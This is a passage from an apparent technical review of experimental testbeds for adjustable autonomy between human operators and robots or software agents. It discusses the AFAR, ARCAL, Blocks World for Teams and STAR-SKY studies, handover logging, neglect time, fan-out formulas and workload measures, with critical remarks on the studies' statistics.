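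Interdependence is useful for describing a task, but it doesn't measure the value of adjusting autonomy. A surgeon and an anaesthetist depend on each other constantly but never swap jobs. A call centre is a textbook case of pooled work, yet software that answers routine calls and passes difficult ones to a person transfers control all day. Interdependence does affect how much disruption a badly timed handover causes. It delays one job in pooled work but can delay everyone in intensive work.

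### AFAR: sharing an airport's ground traffic

*A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010) describes the Airportal Function Allocation Reasoning testbed (AFAR), which simulates ground control at Dallas/Fort Worth International Airport. In AFAR, control of individual jobs moves between a person and software. Schurr and colleagues built it so that designers could study such arrangements early, including in scenarios nobody had planned for.

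A session lasts about 30 minutes and involves roughly two dozen aircraft. Planes land on one runway and take off from another, and the arriving planes have to cross the departure runway to reach their gates. A human ground controller shares the work with an automated agent that can acknowledge an aircraft, give it taxi instructions and permit it to taxi. Two researchers play the pilots and answer the controller by voice.

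A scheduler triggers each change of control. It divides the next several minutes into short slots and assigns each job to the controller or the agent, based on their workloads and the order in which the jobs must be done. It weighs assignment cost, quality of work, lateness and the disruption of changing who does what. The disruption term builds a handover penalty, like *K* in the formula, directly into the switching policy. In an illustration with 15-second slots over 15 minutes, the penalty was strong enough that no job changed hands once started. With similar settings, AFAR would mostly test how to divide upcoming work, and would seldom require a person to take over a half-finished job.

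The pilot study compared this scheduler with a simple rule that assigned jobs in rotation. Automation helped in both conditions, which was sensible because otherwise any benefit might have come simply from having help. On each of two days, two experienced controllers each completed two scenarios, one with each method, for eight runs in total.

| Workload rating | Fixed rotation | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
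| Mental demand | 48.75 | 43.75 |
| Physical demand | 27.50 | 12.50 |
| Time pressure | 55.00 | 43.75 |
| Own performance | 80.00 | 91.25 |
| Effort | 57.50 | 36.25 |
| Frustration | 25.00 | 6.25 |
| Weighted total | 49.00 | 55.00 |

Five of the six workload ratings were lower with the scheduler, but the weighted total was higher. The total weights each rating by how much the controllers thought it contributed to their workload, so a heavy weight on the one rating that rose, their own performance, may explain the result. None of the differences was statistically significant. (The paper gives "all *p* > 1.0", presumably a misprint for 0.1, since a probability can't exceed 1.) Both controllers said they preferred the scheduler, and one said they were very confident that it would step in as traffic grew.

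Schurr and colleagues call the results encouraging, which fairly describes two people's opinions, but they give no figures for delays, errors or aircraft moved, so readers can't tell whether reassigning jobs improved the traffic. When the scheduler gave the automation a job, the researchers playing the pilots carried it out with no input from the controller. The runs therefore show how the division of work felt to controllers, but little about how real automation would have performed.

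### ARCAL: scouting before committing

*Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels* (Bush and Wang, 2017), from the ARCAL project of MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, describes a relief convoy that must cross a region after an earthquake. Software plans the route, and scout vehicles survey the uncertain parts before the convoy commits to it. The main difficulty is that no one may know enough to decide, whereas in AFAR it is finding someone who has time for a job.

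The software divides the map into square cells. For each cell, it stores an estimate of the chance that a vehicle can get through and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It judges a route by multiplying the chances for all the cells along it, so ten cells with a 99% chance each give a route with about a 90% chance. This assumes that the cells are independent of each other. Earthquake damage tends to cluster, and if neighbouring cells are usually passable or blocked together, multiplying their chances overstates the danger of a long route. The software would then ask for help more often than it needs to.

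Risk triggers a change of control. The operator sets a risk limit for each part of the mission, and a monitoring module detects parts that might exceed it. The module may then prompt the operator to step in on that part alone. The operator can also take full manual control at any time. In Bush and Wang's example, a patient's transport may carry no more than a 5% risk. The scouts report that only one of three bridges is usable and that the roads beyond it carry a 10% risk. The operators can accept the extra risk, or take the patient straight to hospital and deliver supplies later by a longer road, in the dark.

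In principle, this is a good task for adjustable autonomy. The software can compare thousands of routes, while the person has to decide how much danger to a patient is acceptable. Delay matters because the patient must reach the hospital within an hour of pickup. Besides deciding alone or asking for help, the system can spend time scouting to find out what situation it is in.

Bush and Wang's actual experiment was much smaller. They were still designing and building the route planner and the adjustable autonomy module, and they tested only the software that steers a scout. A simulated scout had 25 steps to explore a grid of 10 by 10 cells, turning or going straight at each step and earning reward for the uncertainty it removed. It could visit only about a quarter of the cells, so its choice of route mattered. It headed for the most uncertain area and worked through it until it ran out of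 steps. Bush and Wang judge the algorithm effective, but they report no comparison with a simple back-and-forth sweep.

ARCAL describes a plausible trigger, but no person took part and control never changed hands, so there is no result yet on whether the trigger helps.

### Designing the disturbances

Perturbations have to be repeatable so that every participant faces the same test. This conflicts with the need for them to be unexpected, since an operator who knows what is coming will already be prepared to take control.

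An experimenter can trigger a perturbation at a fixed place or at a random time. In the 2019 experiments by Chiou and colleagues, the laser noise began when the robot entered a fixed area. This is easy to repeat, but a participant who drives the route twice can learn where the noise starts. Their 2021 experiment used random times instead, and each of the two disturbances occurred once per run, without overlapping. Participants couldn't predict when a disturbance would start, but noise does more harm in a narrow passage than in an open space, so random timing adds variation to the scores. A compromise is to draw a set of random schedules before the experiment, check that they are about equally hard, and use the same set in every condition.

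Participants in adjustable autonomy experiments choose the autonomy level, so the same disturbance can affect one person while the robot is driving and another who is already driving with the joypad. Only the first person needs to switch. The experimenter could delay the disturbance until autonomy is high, but people who rarely use autonomy would then rarely encounter it, so their task would differ from that of people who use it often. Recording the autonomy level when each disturbance starts at least shows who needed to switch.

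Realism depends on the choice of events. Schurr and colleagues took theirs from interviews with commercial pilots and controllers. Some were minor, such as a pilot deliberately reading back an instruction wrongly. Others demanded more attention, such as a pilot near the front of the departure queue reporting that the aircraft's weight and balance figures haven't arrived. These events are believable and easy to vary, but researchers must deliver their lines the same way each time. In ARCAL's simulation, the person writing the scenario can place a "calamity" flag on a patch of ground by hand or have the software scatter flags at random. The ASIST games in *Minecraft* use physical collapses and lost signals.

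Disturbances become less surprising with repetition, whatever the method. In the 2021 experiment, each of 20 participants did five identical runs, and their trust in the robot and understanding of it rose over time, especially under mixed-initiative control. They had also practised with both disturbances for 20 to 25 minutes beforehand and had to pass a test that included them. This design made sense because Chiou and colleagues were studying learning and wanted everyone to start with a minimum of skill. But it meant that none of the 200 disturbances in the experiment was new to the participants, even on the first run, and only the timing was uncertain.

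That is fine for studying how practised operators share control with a robot, which is most of what a search-and-rescue team does, but it doesn't test how people respond to something they have never seen. Each participant provides only one usable observation of that response per kind of event, because the event is no longer a surprise the second time. An experimenter can get a little more from each participant by using several different events, including some runs in which nothing goes wrong, and adding false alarms so that participants don't learn to grab the controls at every warning. Beyond that, getting more first encounters requires recruiting more people.

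## Setting and switching levels of autonomy

A disturbance gives the operator and the machine a reason to change who is in control, but they can do so only if the testbed supports the change. The testbed must define each level of autonomy exactly and keep the rest of the task the same at every level. It must also let the level change during a run and preserve the state of the task across the change. Blocks World for Teams and STAR-SKY, two testbeds with published experiments, each meet some of these requirements.

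### Defining a level

Each level of autonomy should have a written description, which can be a list of every decision and action in the task, with each assigned to the operator or the machine. For example, the drone might choose its path, while the operator can veto any path within ten metres of an obstacle. Another laboratory can rebuild a level described in this much detail.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010), in *Coactive Design*, distinguish self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can do a task without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. In their account, adjustable autonomy changes only self-directedness. This suggests that changing the level in a testbed should change the machine's authority to act without changing its capabilities. If an autopilot also gains new skills at the higher level, researchers can't tell whether a better score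 came from the skills or from the authority.

The rest of the task can't stay completely constant when the level of autonomy changes. Johnson and colleagues borrow the term "substitution myth" from Christoffersen and Woods for the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one activity without changing the others. For example, an operator who stops steering has to start watching how the machine steers. That extra work is part of the level, so the experimenter shouldn't try to remove it. But the map, the training and the machine's skills can stay the same, and so can the displays, unless a level requires a different one.

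A year later, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that levels of autonomy are an insufficient model for designing complex teams of people and machines, largely because they neglect how teammates depend on one another. An experimenter can partly address this objection by adding a column to the list for what each owner tells the other party. Two levels with identical owners can work very differently if the machine reports its progress at only one of them.

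### Four levels in Blocks World for Teams

The same group tested a nearly silent agent in Blocks World for Teams. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the experiment. *RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015) also describes it and introduces a successor to the testbed. The group predicted that more autonomy would make the agent less of a burden to manage but its activity harder to follow, a problem they call opacity. They therefore expected the team to perform best somewhere below full autonomy.

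The game's coloured blocks are scattered at random across nine rooms, and the team has to bring them to a drop zone in the set order. Each team in this experiment had one person and one software agent. The person moved one avatar directly and gave the agent commands for the other. The players couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

Most human players repeatedly found a block of a colour the team needed and delivered it. The researchers modelled the agent on this routine, then created four levels of autonomy, or "treatments", by moving more and more of the routine from the person to the agent.

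| Decision or action | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 | Treatment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to find a block or deliver one, and which colour | Person | Person | Person | Agent |
| Which room to search | Person | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Sequence of small steps, such as entering a room after reaching it | Person | Mostly agent | Agent | Agent |
| Example of a command | Go to a room | Go to a room and enter it | Find a colour | Achieve the goal |

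When the agent chose the room, it picked the nearest one it hadn't searched. In treatment 4, the agent could complete the whole task alone after a single command. Each treatment offered only its own commands, so nobody could underuse a capable agent by directing it room by room.

Johnson and colleagues ranked the treatments partly by Sheridan's scale, but the scale was little help in ordering treatments 1 and 2, which differ only in how many small steps each command covers. They therefore also used neglect tolerance, the length of time a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. Neglect tolerance rises with each treatment and is unlimited in treatment 4.

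The agent remembered every room it had visited, carried out each job efficiently and never made a mistake, so overtrust could not explain bad results. But it reported only that it had finished a job, not which blocks it had seen or where it was going next.

The participants were 24 students at Delft University of Technology, 17 men and 7 women, aged 19 to 39. They trained until they could complete a simplified version of the task, played each of the four treatments once, and then ranked them.

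As predicted, burden fell and opacity rose as autonomy increased. Both changes were significant on the Friedman test, which compares rankings across conditions: the values were 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, above the threshold of 7.8. People also gave fewer commands as autonomy increased.

The completion times are much less conclusive. Teams were fastest on average at an intermediate level and slower at full autonomy, but the differences weren't significant (*p* = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues attribute this to noise, because times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a coordination error might add 30 seconds. If 160 seconds is the standard deviation and the runs are independent, the difference between two treatment averages has a standard error of about 46 seconds, so the experiment had too little statistical power to detect a 30-second delay.

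The researchers also point out that for 83% of participants, treatment 4 was not the fastest. With four treatments, chance alone would give 75%. In a group of 24, that is the difference between 20 people and 18, and chance would produce 20 or more about a quarter of the time.

Other measures showed more clearly where treatment 4 went wrong. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often than in any other treatment. The two players also wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour, since each goal colour appeared only once. This duplication could hardly happen in the other treatments, because only treatment 4 let the agent choose which colour to fetch.

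Players also lost ten blocks by dropping them in the hallway or delivering them out of order, five in treatment 4 and three in treatment 1. Johnson and colleagues attribute the five to opacity. The evidence for this is weak, because treatment 4 would have five or more of the losses about 8% of the time if each loss were equally likely to occur in any treatment.

The agent's idle time fell significantly from treatment 1 to treatment 4, but the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks. The teams were no faster, partly because the person's idle time barely changed. An experimenter who had recorded only the agent's activity would have concluded that full autonomy worked best.

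The players favoured treatment 3. Of the 24 players, 63% judged it the best-performing team, and only 17% chose treatment 4. They also ranked treatment 3 highest for wanting to play it again, and this result was significant. Their reasons included that they could anticipate the agent and keep some control over it.

The experiment gives good evidence that people lose track of an agent that works alone and reports almost nothing, but much weaker evidence that high autonomy itself hurts performance. People knew where the agent had been when they chose every room for it but not when it chose the rooms itself, so information changed along with authority. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out support for coordination to show the harm of neglecting it. A fifth treatment, identical to treatment 4 except that the agent reports what it has found and is carrying, would show how much of the harm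 came from the lack of reports.

### What a switch has to carry

Each run kept one level throughout, so the experiment compares four fixed-level baselines and doesn't test switching. Adding switching would be fairly easy, since the testbed would need only both sets of commands and a button to move between them. A player might then leave the agent alone while there are many rooms to search and take over for the last few blocks, when both players are likely to go after the same one.

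It would also need to transfer the state of the task when control switches. Suppose the agent has searched four rooms alone and is carrying a red block when the player takes over. The game preserves the avatar's position and the block automatically, but the player knows nothing about those four rooms unless the agent reports on them. Likewise, if the player steers the agent through two more rooms and then hands back control, the agent's memory has to include those rooms. Otherwise the agent, which follows a rule of searching the nearest unsearched room, may go back to one of them.

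Some actions will be half finished when control changes. If the player takes over while the agent is carrying a block to the drop zone, the agent could complete the delivery or stop where it is. Either works, but the testbed should apply the same rule every time. Without a consistent rule, a block that vanishes during the handover because of a software fault would look like a drawback of adjustable autonomy.

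The display has to show the machine's actual state, which is harder when the machine can change state unprompted. Pepper, a humanoid robot that many laboratories use, has background processes that can change its state this way. *WoZ4U* (Rietz, Sutherland et al., 2021) describes control software that continually queries the robot and corrects the screen if the two disagree. A testbed for adjustable autonomy needs the same check for the current autonomy level, or an operator may keep giving orders to a robot that has already taken back control.

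A testbed should let the person, the system or a script change the level of autonomy. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2024) describe the first two in aviation. A script can impose the same switch at the same moment on every participant, so the experimenter can measure the disruption a handover causes separately from how well someone timed it. A script can also replay one participant's switches to another, a design known as a yoked control. If the system can request a change, the testbed also needs a rule for what happens when the person doesn't answer.

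### What teammates tell each other

A second experiment with the same game gives some idea of what the party taking over would want to know, although it involved no software agents. Johnson and colleagues first published it in 2010 as a pilot study. Twelve people played in teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight, and could talk freely. One team of each size adds up to 28 places, so some people must have played in more than one team, and the teams weren't independent.

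Making the required order of colours more complex made the players more interdependent, and they tried to coordinate more often. About 60% of the communication typically concerned either the state of the world, such as which room held which colours, or progress, such as a player having just picked up a block. Players mostly discussed the state of the world and who would do what in the easier games, and progress in the harder ones.

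Players could have finished without any of these messages. Johnson and colleagues call this a "soft" dependency, meaning that the information isn't necessary but may change what the recipient does. They consider the results too early to be conclusive, which is fair because the study had only a dozen people and reported no statistical tests. Still, human teammates volunteered the information that the agent in the four-treatment experiment left out, so block locations and current progress are sensible first candidates for a handover message in this game.

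RT4T simulates a three-dimensional building in which a team of people and robots must check every room, remove everyone inside and separate the "good guys" from the "bad guys". Players have a first-person view, which limits them to roughly what they could see in a real building. Experimenters can import building models of any complexity and use a server to configure the scenario, watch the whole simulation and log the team's data. The software accepts any number of human or robotic players in any combination.

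Johnson and colleagues also wanted to use RT4T to measure resilience, which they define as a team's ability to recognize problems during the work and change its resources, roles and goals in response. This is close to the purpose of adjustable autonomy. But they report no experiment on RT4T itself and describe no control for changing a robot's autonomy during a run.

### STAR-SKY: switching in flight

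STAR-SKY lets control change during a run. In the pilot study by Paul and colleagues, participants flew a simulated Rafale fighter in a fictional conflict. They had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air after the second strike, and avoid no-fly zones and surface-to-air missiles. They also handled radio messages and used data from a drone. After two ten-minute training sessions, each participant flew six missions under three conditions.

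| Condition | Who can control the flight | Who starts a change |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Pilot only | Nobody |
| Manual | Pilot, or an autopilot that controls altitude and heading | Pilot |
| Dynamic | Pilot, or an AI that controls altitude and heading and can fly to the next goal | AI recommends a takeover; pilot accepts or rejects it |

A level needs a written list of owners because its name alone can be ambiguous. In their introduction, Paul and colleagues use "manual" for a mode in which the pilot keeps full control and makes every decision, and "automatic" for one in which an autopilot can take over according to preset criteria. In the pilot study, however, the manual condition includes an autopilot, and there is no automatic mode.

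The averages all favour the dynamic condition. The workload figures come from a standard questionnaire, on which a lower score means less demanding work.

| Condition | Performance | Missed strikes | Time (minutes) | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64.4% | 33.3% | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| Manual | 81.3% | 12.5% | 10.5 | 13.4 |
| Dynamic | 88.8% | 8.3% | 9.3 | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues report neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. The unrounded averages would fit eight flights per condition, which would mean four participants, since each flew every condition twice. If each flight had three targets, as on the paper's example map, pilots would have missed 8 of 24 strikes in the reference condition, 3 in the manual and 2 in the dynamic, so the manual and dynamic conditions would differ by a single strike. This is only an inference from the averages,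 which would also fit a multiple of eight flights.

Even with more participants, the comparison would have two confounds. One is that the aircraft can do more in the dynamic condition. Its AI can fly to the next goal, while the autopilot in the manual condition only controls altitude and heading. An aircraft that can fly itself to the target should save time and help the pilot hit it, whoever decides when to switch. Flights in the dynamic condition were indeed more than a minute shorter. An experimenter could test the recommendations themselves by giving the aircraft the same ability in the manual condition and having pilots decide when to use it.

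The other confound is practice. Everyone flew the conditions in the order reference, manual, dynamic, and then repeated that order. This only partly manages learning effects, although Paul and colleagues say that it manages them. On average, the reference flights came at position 2.5, the manual flights at 3.5 and the dynamic flights at 4.5. An improvement of 7.5 percentage points with each flight would by itself produce the whole performance gap between the manual and dynamic conditions, and 15 of the 24 points between the reference and dynamic conditions. Participants could learn a lot from one flight to the next because the mission stayed the same apart from details such as map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies.

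Reversing the order of the last three flights would have kept steady improvement from practice from favoring any condition. In the order reference, manual, dynamic, dynamic, manual, reference, every condition has an average position of 3.5, so such improvement would affect all three averages equally. Comparing individual flights in the existing data could also help. The first dynamic flight came third and the second reference flight came fourth, so if pilots did better on that dynamic flight, practice would be a poor explanation.

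The results also omit how often pilots accepted a recommendation and how much of each flight the AI controlled. A pilot who rejected every recommendation would have flown the dynamic missions by hand. Paul and colleagues suggest measuring the percentage of takeovers in later work. The pilot study has no fixed-level baseline in which the AI controls the whole flight.

Their advice on handovers is more detailed than the pilot study. They recommend warning the pilot before control changes and showing the reason, for instance that the pilot's altitude control has become unstable. They also divide control into six layers, following a framework by Lundberg and Johansson. The machine handles fast physical actions, such as following a path, and can run standard procedures, such as checklists. People and the machine both adjust settings. Setting goals, weighing trade-offs and interpreting the situation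 stay mainly with people.

This would be a good basis for defining levels in STAR-SKY. The design also lets the AI take control without the pilot's consent when time is very short. Experimenters should treat that as a separate switching policy, since it gives the final decision to the AI rather than the pilot.

### Who plays the machine

The autonomous side of a testbed can be a scripted agent, a working system or a hidden person. The choice affects what researchers can learn about switching from an experiment.

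A scripted agent, like the one in Blocks World for Teams, follows the same rules for every participant. This helps internal validity, because a difference between two conditions can't come from chance variation in the agent's performance. The weakness is that the designer has to guess the agent's strengths and failures. If the agent never errs, the experiment can't show whether people would notice an error in time to take over. An experimenter can script errors, but then has to justify how often they occur and how visible they are.

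Working systems have real failures and delays, which let Chiou and colleagues study conflicts between their switching software and its operators. However, results vary more between runs. The developers may also update the system halfway through a study, so that results from before and after the update describe different versions. Freezing the version avoids this problem, but the results may become outdated quickly.

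The Wizard of Oz method lets a hidden person simulate a machine that doesn't exist yet. One of its weaknesses is that control then passes between two people rather than between a person and a machine.

Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati (2009), in *The Oz of Wizard*, explain what the method leaves out. They write the behaviour of a human-robot system as

*b* = *f*(*r*, *h*, *e*),

where *r* stands for the robots, *h* for the humans and *e* for the environment. A Wizard of Oz study puts the robot's behaviour under the experimenter's control, which reduces the right-hand side to *f*(*h*, *e*). The study therefore doesn't measure how a real machine would behave.

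Such studies also assume that the environment affects the robot and the person independently, which is a poor assumption for adjustable autonomy. When noise corrupts a robot's laser readings, the operator's workload rises because the robot is having trouble, just when control may need to change.

The wizard may also know too much. In a review of 54 Wizard of Oz experiments from 2001 to 2011, Riek found that 90.7% limited what the wizard could make the robot do or say, but only 11% limited what the wizard could recognize. Limits on recognition matter more in a study of switching, because a wizard who can see the whole room will ask for help just before the robot gets stuck, while an autonomous robot might notice the problem only after several failed attempts.

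*Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) reports a related problem in the systems it reviews, where it was often unclear whether the wizard saw through the robot's camera or had an all-seeing view.

The wizard's response speed is another difficulty. The same review found only three studies that discussed latency and two systems that could reproduce the timing of actions. In one study, the wizard had trained on the controls, but they were so complicated that the robot responded late, especially when a participant interrupted unexpectedly. Taking back control is often an interruption of this kind. If the wizard needs three seconds to find the right button, the measured handover time will include those seconds, although software might need almost none.

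Researchers seldom check for these problems. In Riek's review, 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's errors and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Unmeasured errors are especially harmful in comparisons of switching policies, because a wizard who improves with practice will make whichever policy is tested later look better.

Some of this is easy to fix. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) describes two studies that followed Riek's reporting guidelines. The experimenter performed the robot's autonomous tasks. However, software planned the arm's path and the objects stood in fixed positions, so every participant saw nearly the same movement. One study showed the robot on video, which removed variation between tests altogether. In the other, the robot malfunctioned once, and the researchers repeated that trial.

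Rietz and colleagues' free software for the Pepper robot also helps with consistency. It stores an experiment's settings in a configuration file and lets the wizard trigger a whole sequence of speech and gestures with one button. A laboratory could use a separate file for each level of autonomy, so that the wizard sees only the actions the robot may take at that level.

The wizard can also stand in for only the missing part of the machine. If a drone can already fly well but has no policy for asking for help, the wizard can decide when to ask and leave the flying to the software. The wizard should see only the drone's own sensor data and follow a written rule. Before the experiment, two trained wizards can watch the same recordings and mark when they would hand over control. If they often disagree, the rule is too vague for software to follow.

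## What a testbed must record

Suppose two switching policies for the pylon inspection each deliver 57 usable photographs out of 60. Under the first, the drones request help with every bird and branch, and the operator spends the whole shift responding. Under the second, a drone requests help only when it is about to hit something, and a quick operator saves it each time. The scores are equal, but the first policy leaves the operator no time for other work, and the second will probably lose a drone when a slower operator is on duty.

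Robot competitions often have the same problem. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's rescue arenas, where teams earn points for finding victims and lose points for penalties. The score doesn't separate what the person did from what the robot did. Olsen and Goodrich point out in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* that a poor result also doesn't show designers how to improve the interface. A single process measure can mislead too. In Blocks World for Teams, the agent's idle time fell as its autonomy rose, but the teams got no faster.

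### A log entry for every transfer

*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) shows responsibility for a task as a timeline, with one event where automation takes over and another where the operator takes back control. A testbed should record each of these events. The table shows the minimum record, with invented figures for the drone's first transfer at the crane.

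| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Drone asks at 10:42:07; operator takes control at 10:42:19 |
| Who started it | Drone |
| Reason | Obstacle missing from the map |
| State of the task | Hovering 12 metres from the crane, five pylons photographed, battery at 61%, operator typing a report |
| Time until the new party acts effectively | 9 seconds |
| Result | Past the crane after 48 seconds, no photographs lost |

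The first row has two times because the drone hovered for 12 seconds before anyone answered. The log should include requests that the operator refuses or ignores. Otherwise, a policy that generates many unsuccessful requests would look like one that generates few requests. The log should also include the start time of every perturbation. If a sensor fails and nobody notices, no transfer takes place, and only the time of the failure shows how long the problem lasted.

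Software can record why it switched autonomy levels, but a person's reason is harder to get. Operators in Chiou and colleagues' earlier work sometimes switched because they preferred a particular level, and a log of button presses doesn't show whether a switch was due to preference or a response to a problem. An experimenter can replay the run afterwards and ask about each switch, though people may invent a sensible reason for something they did out of habit.

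The hardest entry is the time until the new party acts effectively, because someone has to define "effectively" before the experiment. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, offer a usable definition for navigation. They measure a robot's performance at each instant as

*J* = (*D*(*t*) − *D*(*t* + Δ*t*)) / (*v* Δ*t*),

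where *D* is the length of the shortest route to the goal and *v* is the robot's top speed. *J* is 1 when the robot heads for the goal at full speed, 0 when it makes no progress and negative when it moves away. If a drone with a top speed of 4 metres per second gets 2 metres closer in one second, *J* is 0.5. An experimenter could count the new party as effective once *J* has stayed above 0.3 for five seconds.

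This works for the detour around the crane only if the experimenter's map includes the crane. Otherwise, the first part of the detour looks like a retreat. Olsen and Goodrich describe the opposite error, in which a robot quickly gets closer to its target but is driving into a dead end. That error shows up in the last row of the log because the robot later has to back out.

### How long a robot can do without attention

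An operator who manages several robots has to leave each of them alone for a while. Goodrich and colleagues compare this neglect to a communication delay, because both leave the robot waiting for input. They therefore expected a robot's effectiveness to depend on how long its operator had neglected it, and expected this relationship to vary with the robot's level of autonomy.

Their prototype let a person switch two small robots between five levels: full autonomy, autonomy biased towards goals the person marked on a map, waypoint following, assisted steering by joystick, and dormant. They sketched a curve for each active level. The curve for joystick control starts high and drops sharply as soon as the operator looks away, while the curve for full autonomy stays at a modest level indefinitely. These curves were hypotheses, which the group planned to test by having people steer a robot around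 a building while counting down from 3,653 by sevens.

Crandall and colleagues later measured such curves. They define neglect time (NT) as the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a threshold, and interaction time (IT) as the expected time the operator needs to return it to peak performance. Together they make up the robot's neglect tolerance.

Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes. None had experience with the robots. A student worked with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software then locked the student out of that robot for between 5 and 60 seconds, depending partly on the type of control, and gave them a second robot to guide or two-digit sums to do. Because the software chose the length of each absence, the researchers could plot average performance against time since the student left.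 They also plotted how performance recovered once the student came back.

After 30 seconds of neglect, robots following a list of waypoints were still working at about 40% of capacity. Robots that took one instruction per junction and robots under joystick control had fallen to zero or close to it. But joystick control brought a robot to its peak much faster. The recovery curves also began with a delay while the student worked out where the robot was, and the robot's performance could keep falling during that time. The same delay appears in a transfer log as time before effective action.

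Eight experienced users then drove a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. Performance with waypoints again held up better when users neglected the robot, but the junction-by-junction method now had the higher peak performance. The real robot's estimate of its position was often wrong, so it put waypoints in the wrong places.

Both times therefore depend on the surroundings, the interface, the operators and the threshold. A laboratory that accepts worse performance will report longer neglect times for the same robots. A study of adjustable autonomy should report both times for each level of autonomy and state the threshold.

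### Five robots and one operator

Researchers use these two times to estimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. Olsen and Goodrich start from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes, which is IE/(IE + NT), where IE stands for interaction effort. Its inverse is the number of robots that would fill the operator's time completely. With interaction time in place of effort, this gives the formula that Crandall and colleagues use:

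FO = NT/IT + 1.

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, it takes up 15 of every 75 seconds, or 20% of the operator's time. The formula gives 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. The operator spends 60 seconds on the other four, which is exactly the first robot's neglect time. With a sixth robot, every robot would spend 15 seconds of each cycle waiting below the threshold.

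Crandall and colleagues present the figure as an upper bound for identical robots with independent jobs. Five is a poor target in practice, because the operator would have no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With these figures, three robots keep the operator busy 60% of the time and four 80%, so three would be the limit.

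The schedule also assumes that the robots take turns neatly. If the neglect and interaction times instead vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that each of the five robots waits about 19 seconds per cycle. This happens even though the operator is idle 20% of the time, because sometimes several robots need help at once and at other times none do.

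Cummings and Mitchell add such waits (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1.

A wait of 15 seconds reduces the estimate of how many robots one person can supervise from five to three. In a simulation where one person supervised four armed drones and changed their routes when something unexpected happened, including waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators failing to notice that a drone needed them. The estimate fell by 36% even when the drones were so automated that the operator had to deal only with exceptions. More autonomy in theory lengthens neglect time, the time a robot can be left alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the operator will be paying attention when that time runs out.

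Trust also affects neglect time. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) at first measured neglect time without an operator, by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use, where people stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, or gave the robot shorter tasks because they didn't trust it with longer ones. Olsen and Wood switched to activity time, the average time a robot makes progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time.

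That version gives a different answer if the robot stands still while receiving instructions. In the example, it gives 60/15 = 4, the average number of robots moving at any moment, although the operator is managing five. The two formulas agree only if each robot keeps working throughout the interaction, so papers that report a fan-out figure should also give the formula they used.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the estimates against actual performance. Twelve people used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", along with any robots still inside. Teams of six or eight robots collected about three more objects than teams of two but also lost more robots. The best team size was between four and six.

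The basic formula produced that range only with data from the six- and eight-robot runs. Its estimates rose almost in line with the number of robots in the run that supplied the data. People with only two robots attended to them more than necessary, so neglect periods ended early and the robots seemed to need more attention than they did. Adding wait times to the formula made the estimates more consistent but too low. A laboratory should therefore measure neglect time with about as many robots as it plans to use.

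The formula also fails when robots' jobs overlap. In another experiment by Crandall and colleagues, 24 people managed three robots, and any robot could collect any goal. In complicated mazes, people posted the robots in different areas and ignored those with no goal nearby, and some teams finished much faster than predicted. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the model also ignores false alarms, which take up the operator's time without helping any robot.

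Each pair of neglect and interaction times describes only one level of autonomy, so a fan-out calculated from it may not hold when the level changes. Suppose the operator has to fly one of the five robots, the drone at the crane, by hand for 90 seconds. The other four can each last at most 60 seconds alone, so all of them will be below the threshold for at least the last 30 seconds. The fan-out of five was correct for the planned route, but it doesn't apply during the handover.

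### Workload, awareness and trust

Logs show what people did, but an operator can answer every request on time and still be close to giving up. The usual measure of workload is NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people complete after a run. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration from 0 to 100. They then compare the six in pairs, choosing the one that contributed more to their workload. There are 15 pairs, so the weighted total is

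Σ *w r* / 15,

where *r* is each rating and *w* is the number of times the person chose it.

The total workload score can hide mistakes. On the standard form, a high rating for one's own performance means it went badly. The controllers in the AFAR airport study may well have read that scale backwards, since it was the only rating that rose with the scheduler they preferred. If so, the total counted their success as workload. With that item reversed and the weights unchanged, the total would have fallen.

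Even a correctly completed form gives only one figure for the whole run. That figure can hide thirty frantic seconds after a bad handover if the next ten minutes are quiet, and those seconds matter most in a study of switching. A secondary task, such as the sums in Crandall and colleagues' experiment, shows changes in spare attention as they happen. However, it also adds work, and people may neglect the sums simply because they care more about the robot.

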